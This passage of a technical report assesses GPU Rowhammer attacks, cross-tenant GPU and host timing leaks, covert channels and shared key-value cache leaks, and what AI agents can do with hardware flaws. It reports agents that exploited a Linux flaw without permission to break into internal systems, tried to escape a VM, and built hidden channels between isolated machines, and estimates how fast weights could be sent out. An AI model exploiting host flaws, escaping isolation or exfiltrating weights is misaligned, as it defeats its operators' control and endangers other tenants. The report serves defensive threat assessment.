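Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, summarises the new notice for its members. Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and tells customers not to treat ECC as a complete solution. It also advises them to review how they share GPUs and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and the card's replacement of faulty rows. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

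According to OSG, Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This is true for the 26 usable errors that the card detected, but the silent error led to full control of the host with the IOMMU on. Fixing the driver bugs would close that route, but the attacker could still reach other users' data on the GPU.

Monitoring should still help despite the one silent error, because a careless attacker would set off dozens of alarms before finding such an error, though a patient one could avoid most of them. The four-day preparation was designed not to trigger uncorrectable errors, and Lin and colleagues warn that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Operators would do better to investigate the first unexplained errors than to wait for a large total.

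Nvidia also recommends its data-centre products for customers who need greater assurance. The value of that advice depends largely on HBM.

### Whether HBM and GDDR7 are resistant

Published GPU tests have found no bit flips in HBM or GDDR7. This is the most important limit on these results for AI clusters, because most large models run on GPUs with HBM. None of the attacks in the table would work as published on a cluster of H100s, which use HBM.

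The tests are fairly limited, however. GPUHammer tested one HBM card, the A100, and GPUThor tested another, the A30, using 1 gigabyte of its memory. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also found no changed bits in HBM2e, a later version. GPUThor did not test the H100, its successors, or any card with GDDR7. HotHardware wrote in April that GDDR7 cards seemed safe, but that is weaker evidence than a thorough test would provide.

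GPUHammer cites laboratory tests showing that HBM cells are also vulnerable. The tests used special equipment instead of a GPU and flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations. This is higher than the 12,000 on the A6000, but not by enough to be reassuring. These results suggest that the HBM cards resisted the GPU attacks at least partly because of the defences around the cells.

A failed Rowhammer attack can make memory seem safer than it is. On the same type of GDDR6 card, the A6000, GPUThor flipped thousands of times as many bits as GPUHammer had. DDR5 also seemed resistant until the Phoenix attack succeeded. GDDRHammer failed on Nvidia's newer Ada cards, but *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) explains that the researchers had not worked out how that memory was organised. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the memory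 is safe.

Some cards appear to have better protection. GPUThor failed on several other cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40, and on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X. The A10 uses the same processor design as the A6000, so the difference probably lies in the memory chips or their settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that the resistant cards may have a different version of TRR, and that some GDDR6X cards use refresh management. They accept that these cards may not be vulnerable, but they don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could succeed.

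HBM3, HBM3e and GDDR7 support on-die ECC, as DDR5 does. According to the GPUHammer website, this "likely masks" single-bit errors on the H100 and the RTX 5090, so an attack could disturb cells on these cards without any visible result. ECC protects against occasional errors, but GPUThor and Phoenix show that an attacker who causes enough errors can get past it.

The evidence therefore supports preferring HBM cards to the workstation cards that researchers have already broken, especially for agents that run their own GPU code, but it doesn't justify relying on HBM to isolate tenants who distrust each other on the same card. The researchers took 13 months to get from eight bit flips to a takeover with ECC on, and companies will probably use their current HBM cards for much longer.

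## Data leaks between users of the same GPU

A GPU can leak data between users even if no bits flip in its memory. Some GPUs have let a program read what the previous program left in memory, because that memory was not cleared. On others, a program can infer what another program is doing from small changes in its own speed, much as in the processor attacks described earlier. The software that serves language models can also leak prompts through its own cache, regardless of the hardware. Only timing leaks through shared hardware are strictly microarchitectural, and the three problems need different fixes.

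### Ways to share a GPU

Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and a small model may use only a fraction of one, so owners often divide a GPU among several users. The simplest way is time-slicing, in which programs take turns using the whole processor. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* describes the separation between the programs as "software-level isolation".

Nvidia's virtual GPU system, vGPU, applies the same idea to virtual machines. Each gets a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and they take turns using its processor. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr among the companies that rent out GPUs this way.

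Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time on one GPU. It limits how much of the processor and memory each program uses, but doesn't tie a program to particular hardware. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) warn that users who distrust each other should not share a GPU through MPS, because their programs can interfere with one another.

MIG divides the GPU hardware itself into partitions, up to seven on an H100. According to Nvidia's documentation, each partition has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system", including its own section of the second-level cache and its own memory controllers. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its Kubernetes service and time-slicing for experiments.

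| Way of sharing | What each user gets | What the users still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole processor, in turns | Caches and address-translation hardware, one after the other |
| vGPU | A fixed part of the memory, and the processor in turns | Caches and address-translation hardware, one after the other |
| MPS | A limited share of the processor, all the time | Caches, memory bandwidth, scheduling hardware and video engines |
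| MIG | Its own processor cores, cache and memory | The link to the host and, on some chips, parts of the address-translation or memory-management hardware |

Providers can also combine these methods. According to Nvidia, several virtual machines can take turns using one MIG partition on some newer Blackwell server cards. A customer who rents space on a partitioned GPU may therefore share a partition with other customers.

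### Data left behind in memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) disclosed the best-known case of GPUs not clearing memory between programs. On GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast area that GPU programs use as working space. In the demonstration, an attacker read a language model's answers to another user, even from a different container.

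*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a paper version of the disclosure, reports that an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a task, or 181 megabytes for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters. The fastest timing channel described below would need about eight hours and a cooperating sender to carry that much.

The vendors' fixes were uneven. Tom's Guide's *Hackers can use this flaw to obtain leftover AI data* reported that Apple's M3 computers and iPhone 15 were unaffected, that the M2 MacBook and iPhone 12 Pro were still vulnerable, and that Qualcomm's patch covered only some of its chips. Imagination had released a fix the month before the disclosure. AMD planned one for March 2024, but SecurityWeek noted that it would be off by default, so owners would have to enable it.

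Most AI clusters probably never had this flaw, because they use Nvidia GPUs, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, says the tests did not find it there. In principle, the flaw is also easy to fix by having the GPU clear local memory before another program can use it. Timing leaks have no equally simple fix, because the attacker never accesses the victim's data.

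### Timing leaks between users who take turns

Taking turns on a GPU can itself reveal information. If a program needs more than one turn to finish, the time it takes includes the turns of other users in between, and the length of those turns depends on what the other users are doing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, timed a program that did almost no work and used the results to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training. Across three generations of Nvidia GPUs, they achieved an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications into one figure, and guessing among 20 models would score about 5%.)

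The attack became less reliable on a busy GPU. Its score fell to about 86% with a fixed number of other programs running, and to 50% in the worst case when that number varied a lot. At 50%, an attacker would often be wrong but would still do far better than guessing.

Giving each user a separate cache would not stop this attack, because the attack measures only the schedule. MPS does not stop it either. In a related test, the researchers identified which of 200 websites a neighbour's browser was displaying with 92% accuracy under ordinary time-slicing and 94% with MPS on.

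Jin and colleagues showed that such leaks can also cross from one virtual machine to another. Their attack on Nvidia's A10 used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache of the GPU's recent address lookups. A user's turn on the GPU leaves traces in the TLB that affect the speed of the next user's memory accesses. From a neighbouring virtual machine, the researchers identified websites with up to 91% accuracy and detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2.

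The researchers assumed that the attacker had already reached the victim's GPU, and they did not attack a language model. Nvidia decided that the leak was not a bug, but said that newer designs would isolate the TLB better. The A10 is one of the cards on which GPUThor flipped no bits, so a card can resist Rowhammer and still leak through timing.

Defences against other attacks may not prevent these leaks, and some create new ones. *INVALIDATE+COMPARE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPU cache attack that needs no timer, so removing accurate clocks would not prevent it. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that refresh management, a Rowhammer defence in some GDDR memory, can be used to build side channels. The same is true of PRAC, a Rowhammer defence in server memory.

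### Timing leaks across MIG partitions

MIG prevents many of the older attacks. Kim and colleagues cite several that recovered encryption keys from programs on the same GPU, usually by observing competition for caches or memory. Most cache attacks depend on pushing another program's data out of the cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on an H100 that a program in one partition cannot do this to another partition's data in the second-level cache.

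The remaining leaks go through parts of the GPU that Nvidia did not divide. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that partitions on Ampere cards, the generation that includes the A100, shared the last level of the TLB. On a commercial cloud, they used this shared level to secretly send data from one partition to another. In a preliminary test, they also correctly identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using every time. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia says it has fixed this leak in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

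The partitions also share the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the computer. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used competition for this link to pass messages between partitions. An attacker can use the same competition to spy on a language model only if the model moves a lot of data over the link, and a model that fits entirely in GPU memory moves very little once it has loaded.

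Gu and colleagues then found a leak in the supposedly separate cache. It involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program starts a new task, and on Hopper cards they slow some memory reads in every partition by less than 1%. This slowdown is consistent enough for another user to measure.

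This matters for language models because they run as long series of small tasks. GPT-Neo, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters, started about 19,000 of them to answer one prompt. The timing of these tasks differs between models, and within one model it differs between reading the prompt and writing the answer. From three seconds of measurements, the researchers identified, with an F1 score of 94.3%, which of 20 models was running in another partition. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), they also determined the exact length 97.4% of the time.

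The conditions favoured the attacker, because nobody else was using the GPU and the victim handled one prompt at a time. If a service processed many prompts together, the attacker would learn a set of answer lengths but could not reliably match each length to a prompt. Gu and colleagues reply that people mostly use MIG for light workloads, where handling one prompt at a time is common. That seems fair for a small model in its own partition, but the largest models need several whole GPUs, so this attack hardly applies to them.

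The leak also depends on the GPU generation. The H200 behaved like the H100, but on the older A100 and A30, starting a task did not produce the signal. Cooperating programs could still exchange messages on those cards, but the attack on language models failed. Newer cards are therefore more exposed to this leak, although they are safer against the TLB leak.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found another shared component in Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses data in the processor's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All the MIG partitions share the counters and the driver software that moves the data, so one tenant's activity can delay another's transfers. The paper's attack identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of about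 94%. It also identified which of 25 processor-only programs was running, with a score of 89%.

An attacker usually has to train a classifier on a different machine from the victim's. When the researchers trained theirs on GH200s at one provider and tested it at another, its accuracy fell from 94% to 72%. The lower figure is more realistic, but it may still be optimistic because the test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, and a company's server may load a model once and then run it for weeks. The estimate of prompt and answer length, which had an average error of 4.6 tokens, has a similar weakness because it depended on a signal that appeared when the model finished and shut down. It also came from only 20 prompts to one small model.

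Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and because tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The researchers say their attack does not require a shared NVLink. Nvidia's point about coarseness is reasonable for spying, since model names and approximate lengths are not very sensitive, but it is less convincing for covert channels, where a cooperating sender can encode anything.

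### Timing leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the leaks inside the card, but GPUs in one server still share connections and the host's memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) described attacks between linked GPUs and suggested partitioning, as in MIG, as one defence. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) predicted that such attacks would be harder on the H100, because its cache is larger and because the attacker needs NVLink access to the other GPU's memory, which a secure configuration may not allow.

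Contention on the link itself can also leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and Marquez (2025) measured how traffic over NVLink affected the link's speed and used this to distinguish 18 applications within one virtual machine. The leak also crossed from one virtual machine to another on Google Cloud, where they demonstrated a side channel on Blender, a 3D graphics program, with F1 scores above 88%. They did not demonstrate the attack across virtual machines on a language model.

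A leak published in November 2026 works without a link between the GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports that when the victim's GPU writes to the host's memory, another GPU's reads from it slow down if both use the same memory controller. The slowdown depends more on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU touches than on how fast it writes.

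With this signal, the researchers monitored five language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters running on a neighbouring GPU. They ranked the models' answers by length with a correlation of 0.99, and detected whether a model had refused a request with up to 95.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A neighbouring user could therefore learn, without seeing the request, that someone had asked for something the model refuses to provide.

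Detecting refusals works only if the model's refusals are shorter than its answers. The whole attack also failed on about a third of fresh attempts, usually because it could not separate one answer from the next. More importantly, the victim has to write to the host's memory continuously, as a model does when it doesn't fit on its GPU. In a test on a production-style system running the widely used serving program vLLM, writes came in short bursts, and the leak was too weak to use. The tests crossed boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, but not between virtual machines.

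### What a neighbour could learn

Like the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, these timing attacks require the agent to run its own code on a GPU. An agent that can do so in a MIG partition could try to find out which model is running in a neighboring partition and how long that model's answers are.

This attack identifies a model by choosing from a list that the attacker has studied in advance, so a private model that is not on the list would have no correct match. Two versions of the same model with different training would presumably look almost identical, since they perform the same operations on different numbers. Identifying the model might still help an attacker who knows a weakness in it. The lengths of the prompt and answer can suggest the type of task, because a summary usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

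None of these GPU timing attacks recovered the words of a prompt or answer, or copied a model's weights. GPUBreach did copy weights, but it used bit flips, not timing. A timing attack on a victim that does not cooperate reveals only the parts of its work that affect the hardware's speed, and the numbers inside a language model normally have little effect on how long each operation takes.

Cooperating programs can send much more data. The table allows for errors by using the capacity formula given earlier, and it assumes one byte per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters takes up one gigabyte.

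| Path | Published rate in bits per second | Error rate | Time to send a gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink between two GPUs | 70,000 | 4.8% | 2 days | Zhang and Marquez |
| Shared TLB, Ampere partitions | 31,000 | 0.2% | 3 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Memory counters, GH200 partitions | 15,500 | About 5% | 8 days | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Memory barriers, H100 partitions | 1,570 | Already deducted | 2 months | Gu and colleagues |
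| Host memory, separate GPUs | 20 | Near zero | 13 years | *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel* |

A terabyte would take a thousand times as long, or about five years over the fastest channel. So the largest models are fairly safe from this route, but a program with access to a small model's weights could deliberately send them out in days. To coordinate, two agents in separate partitions of an H100 could exchange a page of text in about 10 seconds. Other users would slow them down. With two busy neighbours, Gu and colleagues measured rates as low as 770 bits a second, about half the peak.

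### Caches in the software that serves models

A prompt can leak without any flaw in the hardware. Before a language model answers, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the serving software can reuse those results and start the answer sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the response. An unusually fast one suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

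*Detokenization Leaks* (2026), a paper on reconstructing a local model's output from cache traces, cites *I Know What You Asked* (Wu et al., 2025), which is about prompts leaking through shared key-value caches. Unlike the caches inside a chip, a key-value cache is a data store that the serving software creates and manages, and it would leak in the same way on hardware with no side channels.

The attacker therefore needs only an account with the service, so even an agent with no GPU could try this if it can send prompts to a model that other customers use. Neither MIG nor a dedicated GPU for the service would prevent it, but the operator can stop this leak between customers by never reusing one customer's results for another. The service then has to repeat some work when different customers send the same text, such as a long document.

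## What AI systems have shown they can do with hardware flaws

Specialists developed the hardware attacks described so far, and some took months. The danger AI agents add depends on how much of this work they could do without a specialist. This section considers four abilities separately, because an agent may well have one and lack another.

| Ability | What the agent beside the payment service would have to do |
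|---|---|
| Recognition | Work out that the host has a flaw somebody has already published |
| Reproduction | Write a working version of the published attack for a machine it is known to suit |
| Adaptation | Make the attack reliable on this host, with its own processor, protections and busy neighbours |
| Discovery | Find a flaw that nobody has reported |

Recognizing and reproducing a known flaw might be enough on a host with its patches switched off, but on a well-maintained host the agent would also need a way around the patches or a new flaw.

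### Recognising a known flaw

To recognize a hardware flaw, an agent mostly has to look up its processor in the lists of affected models that chip makers and Linux developers publish. A program can usually identify the processor it runs on, but an agent inside a virtual machine may find it harder to tell which protections the host has turned on.

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), the security company Trail of Bits described a test in which an agent with access to the host noticed that its owner had switched off the protections against hardware flaws. This led the agent to try using such flaws to escape a virtual machine, but it found them too unreliable even with the protections off.

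### Reproducing a published attack

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write working demonstrations of known attacks. Defenders use these demonstrations to check whether their machines are vulnerable. Experts normally write them by hand and have to rework them for each new processor.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The attacks included the 2006 cache attack Prime+Probe and the original version of Spectre.

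The models did badly without expert knowledge. In one set of tests, Qwen3-Coder attacked an Arm server processor ten times under each condition. An attempt succeeded if the program correctly recovered at least half of the secret bytes. With measuring tools but no expert notes, the model failed all ten times. With the notes added, it succeeded five times. The complete system, which also divided the work between several agents, succeeded seven times.

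Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Seven successes are consistent with a rate from about 35% to 93%, and zero successes are consistent with a rate of up to about 31%. The tests therefore show a real difference between the complete system and a model without notes, but the difference between five and seven successes could easily be due to chance.

In the final evaluation, the system's highest success rates were 100% for Spectre, using Claude Sonnet 4, and 80% for Prime+Probe, using Qwen3-Coder. It could produce a working demonstration in under four minutes for $1.25, so a failed attempt would cost an attacker who has the system very little.

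However, the expert notes helped a lot. The system produced them by comparing the models' failures with working attack code that experts had already written and annotated. Dipta and colleagues needed separate notes for each family of models, because notes that corrected Claude's mistakes often did little for GPT-4o. The results are good evidence that a model can reproduce an attack when given the missing knowledge, but they provide no evidence that it could work out an unpublished attack.

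The demonstrations also attacked sample functions with a known weakness. L1TF Reloaded, the attack on Google's cloud, required finding a usable weakness in an unmodified hypervisor and then locating the key in the victim's memory, and *uGen* doesn't test either of these.

However, the models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the other two in mid-2025, and models have become much better at programming since then. The ten failures without notes therefore don't establish a limit on what the models of December 2026 can do.

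### Adapting an attack to an unfamiliar machine

Two processors that run the same programs can differ in how they predict branches and manage their caches. An attack that works on one may therefore fail on the other. Manufacturers rarely document these differences, so an attacker has to infer them by running experiments on the machine.

*uGen* gives some idea of how much specialised measuring tools matter. Qwen3-Coder succeeded in seven of ten attempts with them and in one of ten without them, with the notes and the division of work kept in place. Settings suited to one family of processors consistently failed on another, and without measurements the model had no good way to diagnose the failures.

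In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents make such measurements on their own. The agents ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They had to answer questions about a processor's hidden properties, such as whether its predictions carry over from one program to another, which some Spectre attacks require. The agents did not attack anything. The work was meant to help researchers judge which attacks a processor might be open to and which protections would work on it.

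The researchers tested the agents on two commercial processors and a simulated one, all based on RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. On one commercial chip, the XuanTie C910, the researchers could check the answers to 16 questions. The agents tried each question five times and were right in 65 of 80 attempts (81.3%). They answered 15 of the 16 questions correctly at least once. On the simulated processor, they were right in 83% of attempts and answered all 20 questions correctly at least once. The researchers had no independent answers for scoring the agents on the other commercial chip, the SiFive P550.

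The C910's design is public, so a model might have read about it. But the researchers varied the simulated processor's settings and hid them from the agents. The agents scored almost the same on both processors, which suggests that they mostly measured the answers rather than recalling them.

An 81% success rate is less useful to an attacker when an attack depends on several properties at once. If it depended on five, and errors were independent, the agents would get all five right on the first try only about 36% of the time. Repeating the experiments would help, but an agent attacking a real target has no known correct answers to check conflicting results against.

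These were also small development boards with four cores, much simpler than a cloud server full of other customers' work. No published test appears to show an AI system spying on another customer of a busy commercial cloud. Human researchers have done this, at least against victims they set up themselves, so for known flaws, the gap between published attacks and what AI systems have publicly been shown to do is widest in adaptation.

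### Discovering a new side channel

AI systems have found new side channels, but the clearest example is in an operating system rather than in hardware. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for ways an ordinary iPhone app could spy on what the user does in other apps. iOS lets apps read measurements such as the phone's overall memory and network use, which can change in characteristic ways when the user opens a particular app or website.

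The system, SCAgent, found 39 previously unreported ways to take such measurements, through 24 parts of iOS. An app using them could tell with 98.1% accuracy which of 100 apps was open, and with 96.7% accuracy which of 100 websites the user was visiting. These accuracies were 4 and 3 percentage points higher than those of the best existing methods.

The researchers had given the system a list of channels from earlier studies, so they repeated the tests without those channels. Accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites, so the new channels were useful on their own. Most of the tests used older versions of iOS. On the much newer iOS 26.4.2, accuracy was 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites, though the app test was small. The researchers reported their findings to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining the reports when they wrote the paper.

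This is a discovery made with limited human help, but not of a hardware flaw. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that measure caches or other hardware directly, and note that moving to hardware would require new measurement methods, noise models and ways to check whether a proposed attack is feasible. Apple can restrict the readings in a software update, as it has done with some earlier ones, but it couldn't remove a processor flaw so easily.

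The language model also tended to propose channels that did not exist or that an ordinary app could not reach, so the system checked every proposal against the documentation and then tested it by measurement. This is fairly quick on iOS, but a proposed hardware leak can take much longer to confirm or rule out.

### Ability and inclination

In tests OpenAI published in October 2026, testers asked agents in separate virtual machines to get around their isolation, and the agents passed information to each other through shared hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. Both sides of a covert channel like this cooperate, which makes it much easier than spying on a victim who doesn't.

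Success at an assigned task is good evidence of ability under the conditions of the test. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a newer model or a longer session might succeed. Neither outcome reveals much about whether an agent would look for a hardware flaw unprompted, because the testers supply the goal. If they also suggest a method, they have given the agent part of the solution.

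This gap doesn't matter when a person steers the agent, because a malicious customer, or a stranger who plants instructions on a web page, provides the goal just as a tester does. The remaining uncertainty is whether the model will refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI initially limited access to their strongest cybersecurity models for fear of misuse, which suggests they did not want to rely on refusals alone.

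When no human is directing an agent, the risk depends heavily on whether the agent is inclined to exploit flaws by itself, and the best evidence on this comes from software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to take control of a machine hosting their test environment, then broke into the company's internal systems. The agents had no permission to exploit the flaw. There is no publicly known case of an agent exploiting a hardware flaw in its host without permission.

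It would be risky to assume that an agent willing to exploit a flaw in Linux would hesitate to exploit one in a processor. An agent trying to get past a barrier has no obvious reason to care which kind of flaw it uses, and would presumably choose whichever seemed more likely to work. However, evidence from one company's agents may not apply to all models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they could behave worse than the models customers use.

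No public test seems to directly measure whether AI agents are inclined to exploit hardware flaws without being prompted. Such a test would give agents an ordinary task that is easier to complete by crossing a security boundary, without mentioning the boundary or any flaw. Researchers would then count how often the agents looked for a hardware flaw that let them cross it. Even a careful test would be hard to interpret, since a capable agent might suspect it was being tested and behave differently.

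### The record in software and firmware

AI systems have found far more new flaws in software than in hardware. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same model wrote a web browser attack that combined four flaws. OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 security issues in the Linux kernel (Fadilpašić, November 2026). A third of those were already under public discussion, so the number of new discoveries is smaller.

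The effect on attacks is less clear. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack.

Firmware is the software built into a device, and it starts before the operating system. In 2026, AI systems from Google and Anthropic separately found the same flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most computer makers base their UEFI firmware. The flaw could let an attacker who can reach a machine while it starts up over a network run code on it before the operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) dates the error to April 2008. The project that maintains EDK II rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

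Google found the flaw in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. Its engineers then built a demonstration that started an unapproved operating system with Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, turned on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or test tools. It also wrote a fix and tests, which Anthropic's researchers checked before the fix went to the maintainers.

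Finding an error that had survived for 18 years is impressive, although the source code was public and nobody had been responsible for that part of it since 2023. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake in the firmware, and the processor itself works as intended. An update can correct the flaw but could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

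In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) came closer to hardware by studying roots of trust, which are chips or parts of chips that make sure a computer starts only approved software. Manufacturers can't change some of the code in a root of trust after making the chip. The researchers' agents examined six bodies of code from three open-source projects. Most of the code was firmware, but one body was part of the design of the OpenTitan security chip, written in the language engineers use to produce its circuits.

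The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as new security bugs. Some are missing safeguards that would matter only if an attacker could also do something else, such as physically disturb the chip. The agents looked for code that lacked such safeguards, but did not carry out side-channel or fault attacks.

*Mjolnir* also includes a fairer test of discovery than most. A model may already have read about a famous flaw, so finding it again proves little. The test therefore uses 34 known bugs that the maintainers fixed after the models' training ended. The agents found 17 of them with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, they found 18 but wrongly dismissed 8 on review, leaving 10. Of the 25 issues found across five repeated runs, 16 appeared in only one run, so an attacker or defender who does more runs would probably find more.

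AI systems can find errors in a chip's design if they can read the design code. Spectre and Rowhammer are harder to find this way, because the features behind Spectre work as designed and the code doesn't describe the physics behind Rowhammer.

### Whether hardware is next

Arteris' mid-2026 article *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* contains the best-known statement that AI had not yet found hardware flaws. It lists what Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found and notes that this included no side channels like Spectre and Meltdown, no UEFI flaws and no other chip-level discoveries. *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Kuehlmann, 2026) presents a shorter version.

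Andreas Kuehlmann runs the security business at Arteris, which sells a product for checking the security of chip designs. The company benefits if chip makers expect AI to discover many flaws. The statement that no such flaws had appeared is fairly credible because it goes against that interest. The article's prediction that they will come soon deserves more caution because it helps sell the product.

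The part about UEFI is already out of date. Google's system had found the EDK II flaw by the end of May, before Kuehlmann's version appeared on June 3, but the flaw did not become public until October. Arteris was writing about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Google's finding doesn't directly contradict it, but Anthropic's model found the flaw three months later.

The part about Spectre still seems to hold in early December 2026. Researchers published several new flaws of this kind during the year, and academic groups got the credit. Kovacs credits the VUSec group with Branch Target Reuse, and MIT researchers published Interrupt Injection. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, and the Belgian university KU Leuven demonstrated all the major types of Spectre attack on RISC-V processors. One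 attack read the Linux kernel's memory on the C910 at 338 bytes a second, about ten times as fast as VMScape. The *ProcReverser* agents later measured these same commercial processors, so human researchers had found the leaks first.

AI systems may have found hardware flaws without being publicly credited. Researchers usually give manufacturers months to prepare a fix before they publish, as they did with Interrupt Injection, so a similar flaw that an AI system found in the summer could still be secret. Academic groups may also have used AI for parts of their work without crediting it with the discovery. Apple, Nvidia and AWS have access to Mythos, according to Arteris, and Intel is a partner in OpenAI's programme. These companies have little reason to announce any flaws they find in chips they haven't sold yet.

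Predictions about what AI will do with hardware flaws differ, and most come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity must prepare for AI driven hardware exploitation* (2026) predicts that the new models will find weaknesses in firmware and hardware as well as software, but it bases this on their record in software. Axel Poschmann, a vice president at the cryptography company PQShield, argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that AI's help with side channels is "more incremental than transformational". He writes that language models are good at connecting information across large bodies of code, whereas side-channel analysis depends on extracting a faint signal from measurements. PQShield benefits if customers believe that hardware still needs specialists.

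### Why hardware may be harder

An AI system can read most of the software it attacks, but chip makers keep their designs secret. Models also have much less material about hardware to learn from. Arteris counts 395 million public software repositories on GitHub but fewer than 900 designs in OpenCores, an archive of open hardware. Dipta and colleagues suspect that models misplace essential parts of an attack partly because their training data contain few complete examples.

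Human researchers don't have the designs either, but they worked out how DDR5 memory and Nvidia's graphics cards resist Rowhammer by experimenting on them. *ProcReverser* shows agents starting to do similar experiments on simpler chips. A lack of training examples also matters less when a system can look up what it needs, as *uGen*'s notes show. Secrecy gives manufacturers an advantage, because they can let AI systems read designs that an attacker can't. Whether this makes customers safer depends on how thoroughly manufacturers look for flaws, and on whether they can still change the chip when they find one.

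The lack of clear feedback is a more serious obstacle. Many software attacks crash a program or yield a file the attacker should not have, so an agent quickly learns it is on the right track. When an attempt to leak data through hardware produces nothing, the agent's code may be wrong, the machine may be protected, or the signal may be lost in noise. In *uGen*, a single agent often blamed protections or noise when its own code was at fault, and then gave up. Lyu and colleagues found that their agents tended to accept a plausible explanation without running the controls that would rule out others, so they added a check that rejects conclusions without sufficient evidence.

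A counterargument is that noise slows attacks more often than it prevents them. L1TF Reloaded usually succeeded on Google's cloud although many of the bytes it read were wrong. Computers are also good at long, repetitive work, and automated searches had already defeated Rowhammer defences without a language model. Poschmann may be right that AI adds little to the statistics, but specialists also spend a lot of time designing experiments, writing test programs and working out why they failed, and agents are getting better at all of these.

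Test machines are also scarce. A company can run thousands of copies of a program and let agents attack them all at once, but a hardware attack needs the right processor or memory chip, sometimes the same card for days, and a failed attempt may crash it. Simulators only partly solve this, because a simulated processor contains only the behaviour its programmers put in. The agents in *ProcReverser* could recover hidden settings from a simulator, but they couldn't use it to find a flaw that exists only in a real chip.

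However, anyone can rent most kinds of server by the hour, and L1TF Reloaded tested its attack on two commercial clouds this way. The shortage hardly exists inside an AI company, where an agent in a large cluster may have access to thousands of nearly identical machines. An attack that works on one of them would probably work on many others. Repeated crashes would make it difficult to practise there unnoticed, but a failed timing attack usually leaves no visible sign.

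## Hardware and placement defences for AI clusters

A company that runs AI agents can't repair the chips it has bought, but it can choose which jobs run on them together. Giving a job its own machine prevents attacks that need another job on the same machine. Cheaper defences let jobs share a machine but remove something else an attack needs, such as a shared core or enough time to finish.

### Dedicated hosts and GPUs

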